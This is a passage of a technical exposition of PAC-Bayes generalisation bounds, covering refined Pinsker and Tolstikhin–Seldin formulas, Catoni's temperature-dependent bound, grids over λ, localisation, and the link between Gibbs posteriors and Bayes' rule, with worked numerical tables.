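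So the randomised predictor has a true risk of at most 0.284 with 99% confidence, compared with a bound of 0.308 from McAllester's theorem. The same inequality also bounds the true risk from below, and both bounds hold together with 99% confidence. The kl reaches K again at p = 0.130, so R(Q) lies between 0.130 and 0.284. The interval extends further above 0.2 than below it because the variance of a coin flip increases as its success probability approaches one half.

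### Pinsker's inequality and its refinement

An explicit formula is easier to interpret than a numerical inverse, and easier to differentiate. We can get one by replacing the kl with something smaller that has a simple inverse. Write r for r(Q), and consider how fast kl(r, t) increases with t:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial t}\,\mathrm{kl}(r,t) = \frac{t-r}{t(1-t)}.$$

The denominator is the variance of a coin flip with success probability t. It is at most 1/4, so the slope is at least 4(t − r). Adding up the slope from r to p gives Pinsker's inequality for two coins,

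$$\mathrm{kl}(r,p) \ge 2(p-r)^2.$$

Combining this with kl(r, R(Q)) ≤ K gives

$$R(Q) \le r(Q) + \sqrt{\frac{K}{2}}.$$

This is McAllester's bound with better constants. In the standard case it gives 0.2 + 0.097 = 0.297. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) obtains McAllester's form in the same way. The square root appears because the derivation replaces the variance with its maximum, as Hoeffding's inequality does.

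For small error rates, a better limit on the variance is t(1 − t) ≤ t ≤ p. The slope is then at least (t − r)/p, and adding it up gives the refined Pinsker inequality, which Seldin traces to work by Katalin Marton and Paul-Marie Samson:

$$\mathrm{kl}(r,p) \ge \frac{(p-r)^2}{2p} \quad\text{for } p > r.$$

Setting the right side to at most K produces a quadratic inequality in p. Its solution is

$$R(Q) \le r + K + \sqrt{2rK + K^2} \le r + 2K + \sqrt{2rK}.$$

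The middle expression is the PAC-Bayes-quadratic bound, which Omar Rivasplata and colleagues published in 2019. The looser bound on the right comes from Tolstikhin and Seldin's *PAC-Bayes-Empirical-Bernstein Inequality* (2013). That paper's main result is a different bound, based on the variance of the losses in the sample. It is much tighter than PAC-Bayes-kl when this variance is far below the average loss, as with a predictor whose loss is always close to 0.3. With 0/1 losses and a low training error, the variance and the average loss are nearly equal, so it improves little on PAC-Bayes-kl.

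### The faster rate at zero training error

At a fixed divergence, K falls roughly as 1/n, while the other complexity term, √(2rK), falls more slowly, as 1/√n. The square-root term vanishes when the training error r is 0.

No relaxation is needed in that case, because kl(0, p) is −ln(1 − p) and the inverse has a formula after all:

$$R(Q) \le 1 - e^{-K} \le K.$$

If the standard case had a training error of 0 instead of 0.2, the bound would be 0.019, compared with 0.108 from McAllester's 2003 theorem and 0.029 from his theorem for sets of perfect predictors.

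The table shows how much each bound adds to the empirical risk at a divergence of 10 and 99% confidence.

| n | McAllester (2003), any r | PAC-Bayes-kl, r = 0.2 | PAC-Bayes-kl, r = 0 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 0.108 | 0.084 | 0.019 |
| 10,000 | 0.036 | 0.026 | 0.0020 |
| 100,000 | 0.012 | 0.0083 | 0.00021 |

Ten times the data shrinks the term by a factor of about three when r = 0.2 and by more than nine when r = 0. The second factor falls slightly short of ten because K contains the logarithm of √n. The calculation holds the divergence fixed, and the term will shrink more slowly if the learner moves further from its prior as the data accumulate.

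A predictor that makes a few training mistakes can still benefit, because √(2rK) is smaller than K whenever r < K/2. Multiplying both sides of r < K/2 by n shows that the number of training mistakes must be less than half the numerator of K. In the standard case, the limit is about nine mistakes in 1,000. A network that fits its training data almost perfectly can meet this condition, unless noise in the randomised weights raises its empirical risk too much.

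### Which explicit formula is tightest

García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, proved two more lower bounds on the binary kl, both of which hold whenever p is at least r.

The first is

$$\mathrm{kl}(r,p) \ge \frac{(p-r)^2}{2p(1-r)}.$$

It keeps a factor that the refined Pinsker inequality throws away. For t between r and p, the variance t(1 − t) is at most p(1 − r), and using this limit in the slope gives the result. Solving for p gives what the paper calls the tighter refined Pinsker bound,

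$$R(Q) \le r + (1-r)K + \sqrt{2r(1-r)K + (1-r)^2K^2}.$$

This is the quadratic bound with (1 − r)K in place of K, so it is never worse, and the difference is largest when r is large.

The other theorem is

$$\mathrm{kl}(r,p) \ge p - \sqrt{2pr - r^2}.$$

Both sides are zero at p = r, so it is enough to compare their slopes as p increases. The slope of the kl is (1 − r)/(1 − p) − r/p, and the slope of the right side is 1 − r/√(2pr − r²). The first fraction is at least 1, and √(2pr − r²) is at most p, so the kl always rises at least as fast. Solving for p gives the refined Tolstikhin–Seldin bound,

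$$R(Q) \le r + K + \sqrt{2rK}.$$

This formula is smaller than the original by K and also tighter than the quadratic bound. At r = 0 it gives K, which is almost exact, while the other three formulas with a K outside the root give 2K.

Here are all the limits on R(Q) for the standard K of 0.01875 at four training errors.

| Formula | r = 0 | r = 0.02 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
|:---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
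| Exact inverse of kl | 0.019 | 0.060 | 0.284 | 0.596 |
| Pinsker | 0.097 | 0.117 | 0.297 | 0.597 |
| Quadratic | 0.038 | 0.072 | 0.307 | 0.657 |
| Tolstikhin–Seldin | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.324 | 0.674 |
| Tighter refined Pinsker | 0.038 | 0.071 | 0.294 | 0.607 |
| Refined Tolstikhin–Seldin | 0.019 | 0.066 | 0.305 | 0.656 |

In the standard case, the original Tolstikhin–Seldin bound is the loosest of the five, although it has a reputation for improving on the Pinsker bound. García-Pérez and colleagues cite Alquier's tutorial as a source that calls it better. At a training error of 0.2, it is tighter than the Pinsker bound only when K is below about 0.0014, which requires about 14,400 examples at a divergence of 10.

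García-Pérez and colleagues found that, for every combination of r and K, the tightest of the five formulas is either Pinsker's or one of the two new ones. Setting the formulas equal gives the values of K at which the tightest one changes.

| Training error | Tighter refined Pinsker | Refined Tolstikhin–Seldin | Pinsker |
|---:|:---|:---|:---|
| 0 | never | K below 0.5 | K above 0.5 |
| 0.01 | K below 0.00025 | 0.00025 to 0.32 | K above 0.32 |
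| 0.05 | K below 0.009 | 0.009 to 0.15 | K above 0.15 |
| 0.1 | K below 0.050 | 0.050 to 0.068 | K above 0.068 |
| 0.2 | K below 0.025 | never | K above 0.025 |
| 0.5 | never | never | always |
| 0.8 | always | never | never |

The refined Tolstikhin–Seldin bound is the best choice for a predictor with few training mistakes and a moderate K, but it is no longer the best once the training error exceeds about 0.107. Pinsker's bound is best when K is large or when the training error is close to one half, where the variance is near its maximum.

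The formulas matter little for a risk certificate, because the exact inverse is always at least as tight as any of them and a computer finds it in a few steps. They are more useful during training, when the bound must be differentiable, although García-Pérez and colleagues also show how to differentiate the exact inverse.

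## Catoni's bound and the role of temperature

The numerator of K in the PAC-Bayes-kl bound contains ln(2√n), or 4.15 for 1,000 examples, because the exponential average in its proof can be nearly as large as 2√n. Olivier Catoni found a way of comparing empirical and true risk for which this average is exactly 1, so its logarithm is zero and the term disappears. But the learner has to choose a positive number λ, the inverse temperature, before seeing the data. In the standard case, a good choice lowers the limit on the true risk from 0.284 to 0.274, while a poor one can raise it above McAllester's 0.308.

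### Energy, temperature and free energy

In statistical mechanics, a Gibbs measure gives each possible state of a system of many particles a probability proportional to exp(−E/T), where E is the energy of the state and T is the temperature. At high temperature the probability is spread over many states, and at low temperature it is concentrated near the state of lowest energy. *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification* (Catoni, 2007) applies the same mathematics to large sets of classifiers. A classifier corresponds to a state, its training error to the energy, and λ to 1/T.

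The physical quantity that matters most here is the free energy. For a given training sample it is

$$-\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln \mathbb{E}_{h\sim P}\, e^{-\lambda r(h)} = \min_Q\left\{r(Q) + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)}{\lambda}\right\}.$$

The equality is the case of the change-of-measure inequality in which both sides are equal, and the Gibbs posterior attains the minimum. On the right side, one unit of divergence counts as much as n/λ training mistakes. With n = 1,000 examples, that is ten mistakes at λ = 100 and one mistake at λ = 1,000. A learner at a low temperature (a large λ) will therefore move further from its prior to remove a training mistake.

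### Deriving the bound

Take a predictor h with a loss of 0 or 1. On one example, the average of exp(−λ × loss/n) is 1 − R(h) + R(h)exp(−λ/n). The examples are independent, so the averages multiply:

$$\mathbb{E}_S\, e^{-\lambda r(h)} = \left[1-\left(1-e^{-\lambda/n}\right)R(h)\right]^n.$$

The logarithm of such an average is called a log-Laplace transform. McAllester's proof replaced it with Hoeffding's upper bound, and Catoni's earlier versions approximated it with Bernstein's inequality. Catoni reports that keeping the exact expression gave simpler and tighter results.

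Now define a function Φ by

$$\Phi(p) = -\frac{n}{\lambda}\ln\left[1-\left(1-e^{-\lambda/n}\right)p\right].$$

It rises from 0 at p = 0 to 1 at p = 1, is convex, and lies a little below p in between. The right side of the previous equation is exp(−λΦ(R(h))), and therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_S\, e^{\lambda[\Phi(R(h))-r(h)]} = 1.$$

For losses between 0 and 1, the average here is at most 1, whereas the corresponding average in McAllester's proof was at most 4n. Catoni assumes only that the examples are independent. If they come from different distributions, the bound of 1 still holds, provided that R(h) means the error probability averaged over those distributions.

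The remaining steps are familiar. Put f(h) = λ[Φ(R(h)) − r(h)] into the change-of-measure inequality and apply Markov's inequality once. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all Q,

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}\big[\Phi(R(h))-r(h)\big] \le \mathrm{KL}(Q,P)+\ln\frac1\delta.$$

Since Φ is convex, Φ(R(Q)) is at most the average of Φ(R(h)). Dividing by λ and inverting Φ gives Catoni's Theorem 1.2.6: for any λ > 0 fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior Q satisfies

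$$R(Q) \le \frac{1-\exp\left(-\frac{\lambda r(Q)}{n}-\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)+\ln\frac1\delta}{n}\right)}{1-e^{-\lambda/n}}.$$

Unlike the PAC-Bayes-kl bound, Catoni's bound needs no numerical inversion. In the standard case, KL(Q,P) + ln 1/δ = 14.61. At λ = 427 the exponent in the numerator is 0.0855 + 0.0146 = 0.1001, so the numerator is 0.0952. Dividing by the denominator, 0.3477, gives an upper bound of 0.274 on the true risk.

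### Where the square root went

It is common to describe the PAC-Bayes penalty as growing with the square root of the divergence. For Catoni's bound at a fixed λ this is wrong. Because 1 − exp(−x) is at most x, the theorem implies

$$R(Q) \le \frac{\lambda}{n\left(1-e^{-\lambda/n}\right)}\left[r(Q)+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)+\ln\frac1\delta}{\lambda}\right],$$

which is a straight line in KL(Q,P). (At λ = 427 this simpler form gives 0.288 in the standard case.) The original bound bends slightly below the line. At λ = 427, raising the divergence from 0 to 10 adds 0.026 to the bound, and so does raising it from 10 to 20.

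The square root appears when λ is allowed to vary with the divergence. Write d for KL(Q,P) + ln 1/δ and r for r(Q). If λ is well below n and d/λ is small, expanding the exponentials gives approximately

$$R(Q) \lesssim r+\frac{\lambda\, r(1-r)}{2n}+\frac{d}{\lambda}.$$

A larger λ shrinks the last term and enlarges the middle one. The two are equal, and their sum smallest, at

$$\lambda=\sqrt{\frac{2nd}{r(1-r)}}, \qquad\text{where the bound is about}\qquad r+\sqrt{\frac{2r(1-r)\,d}{n}}.$$

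Catoni recommends this λ. In the standard case it is √(29,210/0.16) ≈ 427. The exact optimum is 411, but the bounds at the two values agree to three decimal places.

The factor r(1 − r) is the variance of a 0/1 loss with mean r. An earlier bound of Catoni's, from 2003, uses Hoeffding's inequality and so has the largest possible variance in its place. Alquier starts his tutorial with this version because Catoni's technique lets him prove almost every type of PAC-Bayes bound in the same way:

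$$R(Q)\le r(Q)+\frac{\lambda}{8n}+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)+\ln\frac1\delta}{\lambda}.$$

Its best λ in the standard case is 342, which gives 0.285.

The next table shows the bound from Theorem 1.2.6 for 1,000 examples, a training error of 0.2 and 99% confidence. The middle column keeps λ at 427. The last column assumes that the learner fixed the ideal λ for each row's divergence in advance.

| KL(Q,P) | Bound at λ = 427 | Ideal λ | Bound at ideal λ |
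|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.248 | 234 | 0.240 |
| 10 | 0.274 | 411 | 0.274 |
| 20 | 0.300 | 528 | 0.298 |
| 40 | 0.351 | 700 | 0.335 |
| 100 | 0.498 | 1,044 | 0.415 |

The ideal λ also depends on the training error. If r(Q) is 0, the middle term of the approximation vanishes and the bound keeps improving as λ grows. In the limit it becomes

$$R(Q)\le 1-\exp\left(-\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)+\ln\frac1\delta}{n}\right),$$

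or 0.0145 at a divergence of 10, compared with 0.019 from the PAC-Bayes-kl bound. But a learner that commits itself to this limit and then makes any training mistakes gets a bound of 1.

No temperature can make up for a prior that puts too little weight on good predictors. *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (2025) gives conditions under which Catoni's bound cannot provide a desired guarantee at any temperature. These depend on the prior probability near the lowest achievable risk, and hardly at all on how the prior spreads the rest over bad predictors. For instance, a bound of 0.3 in the standard case requires a divergence of at most 21.1, even at the best λ. If Q is the prior restricted to a set of predictors, that set needs a prior probability of at least 7 × 10⁻¹⁰.

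### Why λ cannot follow the data

For each λ, the bound may fail on a set of samples with total probability at most δ, and this set can differ from one λ to the next. A learner that chooses λ after seeing its sample could therefore pick a value for which the bound fails on that sample. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Multivariate Linear Regression and Linear Autoencoders* (2025) notes, in discussing gradient descent, that tuning λ on the data makes it a random variable, while the proof assumes a constant.

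Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2023), in *More PAC-Bayes bounds*, found this mistake in two published extensions of McAllester's bound, one by Guedj and Pujol and the other by Hellström and Durisi. Both proofs used an intermediate bound with a fixed parameter and then optimised the parameter as if it were free. Hellström and Durisi later repaired their proof.

One valid option is to guess λ. In the standard case, any λ between about 240 and 690 gives a tighter bound than PAC-Bayes-kl, so the guess can be rough. Halving or doubling the best value raises the bound by about 0.02. However, the bound is 0.357 at λ = 100 and 0.393 at λ = 2,000.

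The alternative is to list values of λ in advance and divide δ among them, as the Occam bound does among predictors. Catoni's Theorem 1.2.8 uses the powers of a number α > 1 and gives λ = αᵏ the share δ/((k+1)(k+2)), for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. These shares add up to δ, because 1/((k+1)(k+2)) equals 1/(k+1) − 1/(k+2) and all but the first term cancel in the sum. The learner can then evaluate the bound at every one of these values, with ln((k+1)(k+2)) added to the divergence, and keep the smallest result. Values of λ below 1 can be left out because the bound there exceeds 1 at any usual confidence level.

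With α = 2, the grid points nearest the optimum are 256 and 512. At λ = 512 = 2⁹, the extra term is ln 110 = 4.70 and the bound is 0.286. At λ = 256, the bound is 0.301. The extra term grows very slowly because k is itself a logarithm of λ. Doubling λ from 512 to 1,024 would raise the term from 4.70 to 4.88.

A finer grid comes closer to the optimum, but each point gets a smaller share of δ. A grid of powers of 1.5 includes 438, which is almost ideal, but the bound there is 0.288. Catoni also derives a closed formula that covers values between grid points. It multiplies the divergence by α and is much looser, giving 0.326 when α = 2.

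His shares have to cover infinitely many values of λ. When the sample size is known in advance, a short list of values can give a tighter bound. Alquier describes a grid that John Langford and Rich Caruana used, made up of the powers of e between 1 and n. For 1,000 examples, the grid has seven values. Equal shares add ln 7 = 1.95 to the divergence, and the bound at e⁶ ≈ 403 is 0.279, partly because 403 happens to be close to 411. Listing every whole number from 1 to 1,000 instead would add 6.91 and give 0.291.

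### The kl bound as Catoni's bound at every temperature

There is also a way to cover all positive λ without a grid. For q between 0 and p, the binary kl satisfies

$$\mathrm{kl}(q,p)=\max_{\lambda\ge0}\left\{-\ln\left[1-\left(1-e^{-\lambda/n}\right)p\right]-\frac{\lambda q}{n}\right\}.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero shows that the maximum occurs at

$$\lambda=n\ln\frac{p(1-q)}{q(1-p)},$$

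which is 411 for q = 0.2 and p = 0.274. The expression in braces is the quantity that Catoni's theorem limits for one λ. So if kl(r(Q), R(Q)) is at most K, the expression is at most K for every λ simultaneously. This is Catoni's bound again, with ln(2√n/δ) in place of ln(1/δ), and it now allows the learner to choose λ after seeing the data.

Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues state this version as a theorem, with the slightly smaller constant 2 + √(2n). Minimising the bound over λ gives the same value as inverting the kl, so the limit in the standard case is again 0.284. Its advantage is that, for each λ, it is an explicit formula in r(Q) and KL(Q,P). *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) adopted it instead of the fixed-λ bound used in earlier work on language models.

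Here are the bounds for the standard case, all at 99% confidence.

| Bound | Choice of λ | Limit on R(Q) |
|:---|:---|---:|
| McAllester (2003) | none needed | 0.308 |
| Catoni, powers of 2 | after the data | 0.286 |
| Catoni's 2003 version | fixed at 342 | 0.285 |
| PAC-Bayes-kl | none needed | 0.284 |
| Catoni, all λ at once | after the data | 0.284 |
| Catoni, powers of e up to n | after the data | 0.279 |
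| Catoni, Theorem 1.2.6 | fixed at 427 | 0.274 |

The four limits between 0.284 and 0.286 are too close for their ranking to carry over to other cases. Most of the improvement on McAllester's theorem comes from dropping or shrinking the ln n + 2 in its numerator, and the rest from using a variance of about 0.16 instead of 1/4.

### Catoni's figure of 0.2604

The monograph also gives a smaller limit, 0.2604, for what looks like the same example. It comes from Catoni's Theorem 1.2.2, with 1,000 examples, an average empirical risk of 0.2 and an average divergence of 10. This theorem has no confidence parameter. It bounds the expectation of R(Q) over all training samples, and the 0.2 and the 10 are also expectations over samples. A learner with a single sample cannot compute these expectations, and the true risk R(Q) after training on that sample may well exceed 0.2604.

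The proof differs from that of Theorem 1.2.6 only at the end. Jensen's inequality moves the average over samples inside the exponential, so the proof doesn't need Markov's inequality, which would add a ln 1/δ term. Alquier, who uses such bounds because their proofs are shorter, notes that they are not strictly PAC bounds. He recalls the statistician Alexandre Tsybakov suggesting the name "EAC", for "expectedly approximately correct".

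Catoni included bounds in expectation because practitioners often replace the constants in a theorem with smaller ones that work better, and these bounds indicate how far the constants can shrink before they contradict the theory. He warned, though, that selecting a predictor this way is "a hazardous business", since a random quantity can have a smaller average than another and still usually be the larger of the two.

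### A guarantee for one draw

Like McAllester's theorem, Theorem 1.2.6 limits only the average true risk over draws from Q. Many learners would rather draw one predictor and keep it, and Catoni's Theorem 1.2.7 covers this case. Fix λ and a rule for turning data into a posterior Q. With probability at least 1 − δ over both the sample and the draw of h from Q,

$$R(h)\le\frac{1-\exp\left(-\frac{\lambda r(h)}{n}-\frac1n\left[\ln\frac{Q(h)}{P(h)}+\ln\frac1\delta\right]\right)}{1-e^{-\lambda/n}}.$$

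The training error of the drawn predictor h replaces the average training error, and the log ratio at h replaces the KL divergence, which is the average of that log ratio.

The proof starts from the fact that the average of exp(λ[Φ(R(h)) − r(h)]) over samples and over h drawn from P is at most 1. Multiplying the exponential by P(h)/Q(h) turns this into an average over h drawn from Q. Markov's inequality then gives the bound, without the change-of-measure inequality. The result holds for one rule at a time, whereas Theorem 1.2.6 holds for all posteriors at once.

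In the Gaussian version of the standard case, with ten weights that each move by √2, the log ratio of a random draw has a normal distribution with mean 10 and standard deviation √20 = 4.47. At λ = 427, a draw with a training error of 0.2 and a log ratio of 10 has a limit of 0.274. The limit is 0.262 if the log ratio is one standard deviation lower and 0.285 if it is one standard deviation higher.

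*A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds* (2021) follows the same route but replaces the log ratio with the Rényi divergence, a relative of the KL divergence. The Rényi divergence has the same value for every draw, but the term for the confidence level is larger than ln 1/δ. Alquier describes how Clerico and colleagues applied this approach to gradient descent from a random starting point. The prior is the distribution of the starting point and the posterior is that of the end point, so the only random draw is the initialisation that training makes anyway.

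### Priors that depend on the unknown risk

A prior must not depend on the training sample, but it may depend on the distribution that the sample comes from. Catoni uses distribution-dependent priors in what he calls localisation.

Let Q̄ be the average of the posterior over all possible training samples. The expected divergence then splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_S\,\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)=\mathbb{E}_S\,\mathrm{KL}(Q,\bar Q)+\mathrm{KL}(\bar Q,P).$$

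The first term on the right is the mutual information between the sample and the predictor drawn from Q, which measures how much the predictor reveals about the sample. The second is the amount added by using P instead of Q̄ as the prior. If P is spread evenly over a large class, most of this amount comes from the weight P puts on predictors so bad that Q would give them little weight for any sample.

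Computing Q̄ requires knowing the data distribution. Catoni approximates Q̄ by reweighting P by exp(−βR(h)), where β is another inverse temperature, usually smaller than λ. This local prior favours predictors with a low true risk, so it also depends on the unknown distribution. But the divergence of Q from it can be bounded using only the divergence of Q from the empirical version, P reweighted by exp(−βr(h)), and the gap between R(Q) and r(Q). Substituting this into the original bound puts R(Q) on both sides, and for suitable β one can solve for R(Q).

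The result is simplest in expectation. Write P_β for the empirical version of the local prior. For β below n/2,

$$\mathbb{E}_S R(Q)\le\frac{1}{1-2\beta/n}\,\mathbb{E}_S\left[r(Q)+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q,P_\beta)}{\beta}\right].$$

When a learner uses P_β itself as its posterior, the divergence term is zero, but the factor in front is larger. For β = 100 and 1,000 examples, the factor is 1.25, compared with at most 1.053 without localisation.

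Catoni works out a 99% bound for 1,000 examples, a lowest training error of 0.2 and an "empirical dimension" of 10. The empirical dimension behaves like a number of parameters and measures how quickly the average training error approaches its minimum as the temperature falls. An empirical dimension of 10 is not the same as a divergence of 10, so these results do not belong in the table above. For the Gibbs posterior with λ = 693, the localised bound is 0.332 and his ordinary bound is 0.355. Localisation reduces the complexity from 52.4 to 19.8, but it doubles the ln 1/δ term and increases the weight on the training error. A simplified localised formula, with λ = 200, gives a looser bound of 0.475.

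Localisation helps most when the sample is large relative to the complexity of the model. Catoni warned that his most sophisticated results are not necessarily the most useful, because their constants are looser. He expected samples of images, speech or DNA to be small relative to model complexity, and advised people who work with such data to try the simplest bounds first. Localisation also works poorly across models of different sizes, because the largest model usually reaches the lowest training error even when a smaller one would predict better. He therefore localised within each model instead.

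Critics had argued that a union bound could provide essentially everything PAC-Bayes theory offers. Catoni conceded that this is nearly true for priors and posteriors concentrated on single points, but thought that union bounds alone could hardly produce the localised results. According to Alquier, other researchers overlooked localisation and later rediscovered a version of it as "mutual information bounds".

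### How much tighter the bounds could be

The general theorem behind McAllester's, Catoni's and the PAC-Bayes-kl bounds leaves open which convex function compares the two risks. In *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021) proved that for any given empirical risk and divergence, no convex function gives a tighter bound than Catoni's at the ideal λ. The resulting bound equals the PAC-Bayes-kl bound without its ln(2√n) term. In the standard case this is 0.274, the lowest limit that any choice of convex function can give.

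The result does not justify tuning λ on the data. Hellström and Guedj (2023), in *Comparing Comparators in Generalization Bounds*, stress that nobody has proved the kl bound without the logarithmic term. Langford had asked in 2002 whether that term could be removed. Foong and colleagues showed that, on average over samples, no bound from the general theorem can be lower than this unproven version.

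Whether one fixed λ gets near the floor depends on how much the empirical risk and divergence vary. A numerical test with 30 examples used two equally likely pairs of values. When the pairs were an empirical risk of 2% with a divergence of 1 and a risk of 5% with a divergence of 2, a single Catoni bound was nearly optimal. When they were 30% with a divergence of 1 and 40% with a divergence of 50, every fixed λ gave a looser bound on average than the PAC-Bayes-kl bound, and a convex function represented by a small neural network gave a tighter bound than both.

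These differences matter when samples are small. The term ln(2√n)/n is 0.004 for 1,000 examples but 0.08 for 30. Holding out a test set from a small sample also leaves very few examples for training. Foong and colleagues therefore compared PAC-Bayes bounds with test-set bounds on artificial classification problems with one input variable and 30 or 60 examples. For each bound, they trained a separate learning algorithm on 80,000 such problems to minimise that bound on average. They computed the bounds on 1,024 new problems at 90% confidence. The PAC-Bayes learners could use part of the data to choose a prior and the rest to compute the bound.

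The PAC-Bayes-kl bound was the loosest. Catoni's bound, the learned convex function and the unproven floor were almost identical, so a better comparison function could gain little. With 40% of the data assigned to the prior, Catoni's bound was slightly tighter than any test-set bound based on the Chernoff inequality. But the tightest guarantees came from the test-set bound that uses the exact binomial distribution. It is the largest true error at which the probability of making so few mistakes is still at least δ. For 200 mistakes on 1,000 held-out examples at 99% confidence, it is about 0.231, compared with 0.240 from the Chernoff bound.

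Foong and colleagues traced part of the gap to the general theorem. If the learner leaves Q equal to P, the theorem could at best give the Chernoff bound, so no choice of convex function recovers the binomial bound. They left open whether a different kind of PAC-Bayes proof could recover it. Their experiment was set up to favour the PAC-Bayes learners, partly by giving them many similar problems to train on, which an ordinary application lacks.

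The test-set learner had the tighter certificate but was the worse predictor. With 40% of the data used for training and 60% for testing, its true error was roughly twice that of the PAC-Bayes learner at the same split. The PAC-Bayes learner could use all the examples to choose its posterior.

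## Gibbs posteriors, Bayesian inference and majority votes

For a fixed λ, the posterior that minimises Catoni's bound has an explicit formula.

### The posterior that minimises the bound

Catoni's bound depends on Q only through λr(Q) + KL(Q,P), and it increases with that sum. The Gibbs posterior reweights the prior by an exponential of the training error:

$$Q_\lambda(h)=\frac{P(h)\,e^{-\lambda r(h)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\mathbb{E}_{h\sim P}\,e^{-\lambda r(h)}.$$

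Taking logarithms gives ln P(h) = ln Q_λ(h) + λr(h) + ln Z. Substituting this into the definition of KL(Q,P) yields

$$\lambda r(Q)+\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)=\mathrm{KL}(Q,Q_\lambda)-\ln Z.$$

Only the first term on the right depends on Q, and it is zero when Q = Q_λ and positive otherwise. The Gibbs posterior is therefore the unique minimiser, and the bound at the minimum is

$$R(Q_\lambda)\le\frac{1-(\delta Z)^{1/n}}{1-e^{-\lambda/n}}.$$

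The same limit applies to a single predictor drawn from Q_λ and kept. Catoni's theorem for one draw contains the sum λr(h) + ln(Q_λ(h)/P(h)), which equals −ln Z for every h when Q_λ is the Gibbs posterior. Catoni points out that the two theorems then give identical bounds.

Take three hypotheses, 1,000 training examples and 99% confidence. The learner's prior strongly favours A, which has the highest training error.

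| Hypothesis | Prior | Training error | Weight at λ = 100 | Weight at λ = 400 |
|:---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.215 | 0.0000002 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.431 | 0.003 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.354 | 0.997 |

C makes 20 fewer mistakes than B. At λ = 100 this multiplies C's weight relative to B's by e² ≈ 7.4, but the prior favours B by nine to one, so B still has slightly more weight. At λ = 400 the factor is e⁸ ≈ 2,981. The bound is 0.292 at λ = 100 and 0.259 at λ = 400. At λ = 100, it would be 0.303 if the posterior either put all its weight on C or equalled the prior.

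McAllester's 2003 bound contains no λ, but McAllester proved that for a finite class a Gibbs posterior minimises it too. Its inverse temperature, β, has to satisfy

$$\beta=2\sqrt{(2n-1)\left(\mathrm{KL}(Q_\beta,P)+\ln\tfrac1\delta+\ln n+2\right)}.$$

The right side is the reciprocal of the slope of the complexity term, so at the optimum a small increase in divergence raises the complexity term by as much as it lowers the training error. With the standard divergence of 10, the right side equals 434, close to the 427 that Catoni's formula gives. But the divergence depends on β, and the equation can have several solutions, some of which are only local minima of the bound.

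The bound can have more than one local minimum in Q even with only two rules. Suppose a default rule has nearly all the prior weight and a training error of 0.3, while a 200-bit rule has prior weight 2⁻²⁰⁰ and a training error of 0.1. The bound is 0.382 with all of Q's weight on the default rule and 0.376 with all of it on the long rule, but an even split gives 0.403, which is higher than both. A learner that starts at the prior and makes small improvements will therefore stay with the default rule. Catoni's objective at a fixed λ avoids this problem because it is convex in Q, so any local minimum is also global.

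A posterior can come close to the best possible bound without the exponential form. McAllester also analysed a cruder posterior, the prior restricted to predictors whose training error lies in a window of width 1/n. For losses that vary continuously with the parameters, and under mild conditions on the prior, its bound exceeds the best possible one by at most 1/n plus the increase from adding another ln n under the square root. With the numbers of the standard case, this maximum excess is about 0.016.

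### Bayes' rule as a special case

A probabilistic classifier h gives each label y a probability p(y|x,h). Its log loss on an example is −ln p(y|x,h), so its total log loss on the training set, nr(h), is minus the logarithm of the likelihood. Setting λ = n in the Gibbs posterior then gives

$$Q_n(h)=\frac{P(h)\prod_{i=1}^n p(y_i\mid x_i,h)}{Z},$$

which is Bayes' rule. The normalising constant Z is the evidence, also called the marginal likelihood. By the identity above, the smallest value of nr(Q) + KL(Q,P) is −ln Z.

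*PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference* (Germain, Bach and colleagues, 2016) used this to connect two ways of choosing between models. The Bayesian method is to pick the model with the highest evidence, while the PAC-Bayesian method involves computing the bound for each of L models, with a confidence parameter of δ/L, and picking the one with the lowest bound. With log loss, λ = n and equal treatment of the models, both methods choose the same model. Peter Grünwald had already published the identity, but without bounds on the loss for new data.

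Germain and colleagues illustrated the trade-off with a textbook experiment. They drew 15 points from a sine curve with Gaussian noise of variance 1/4 and fitted polynomials of degree 1 to 7. The evidence was highest for degree 3. The average training loss fell sharply between degrees 2 and 3 and only slightly afterwards, while the KL divergence rose with every degree. The loss on 1,000 test points tended to increase beyond degree 4.

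Log loss is unbounded, however, and *Learning under Model Misspecification* (2019) notes that most PAC-Bayes bounds do not cover it. One remedy is to exclude extreme predictions. If no classifier in the model gives any label a probability below 0.01, log loss lies between 0 and 4.61. Rescaling it to run from 0 to 1 turns λ = n into λ = 4.61n, or 4,605 for 1,000 examples, about ten times the λ recommended in the standard case. Catoni's bound is loose when λ is this large relative to n. With an average training log loss of 0.5, the limit on the true log loss is 1.83 even with infinitely many examples.

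For regression, Germain and colleagues assumed instead that the loss is sub-gamma, which limits how heavy its tails can be. For two constants s² and c < 1 that describe the tails, they proved

$$R(Q)\le r(Q)+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)+\ln\frac1\delta}{n}+\frac{s^2}{2(1-c)}.$$

The last term does not shrink as n grows. In their test, linear regression with 20 input variables at 95% confidence, s² was about 0.280 and c about 0.005, so the term was 0.14. For samples of up to a million, the bound was still tighter than two bounds for bounded losses, computed on log loss cropped to the range 1 to 4. Setting λ = √n removes the permanent gap, but the resulting bound was informative only above roughly 100,000 examples, and the Bayesian posterior no longer minimises it. The constants s² and c also depend on the noise and the true regression weights, which are unknown for real data.

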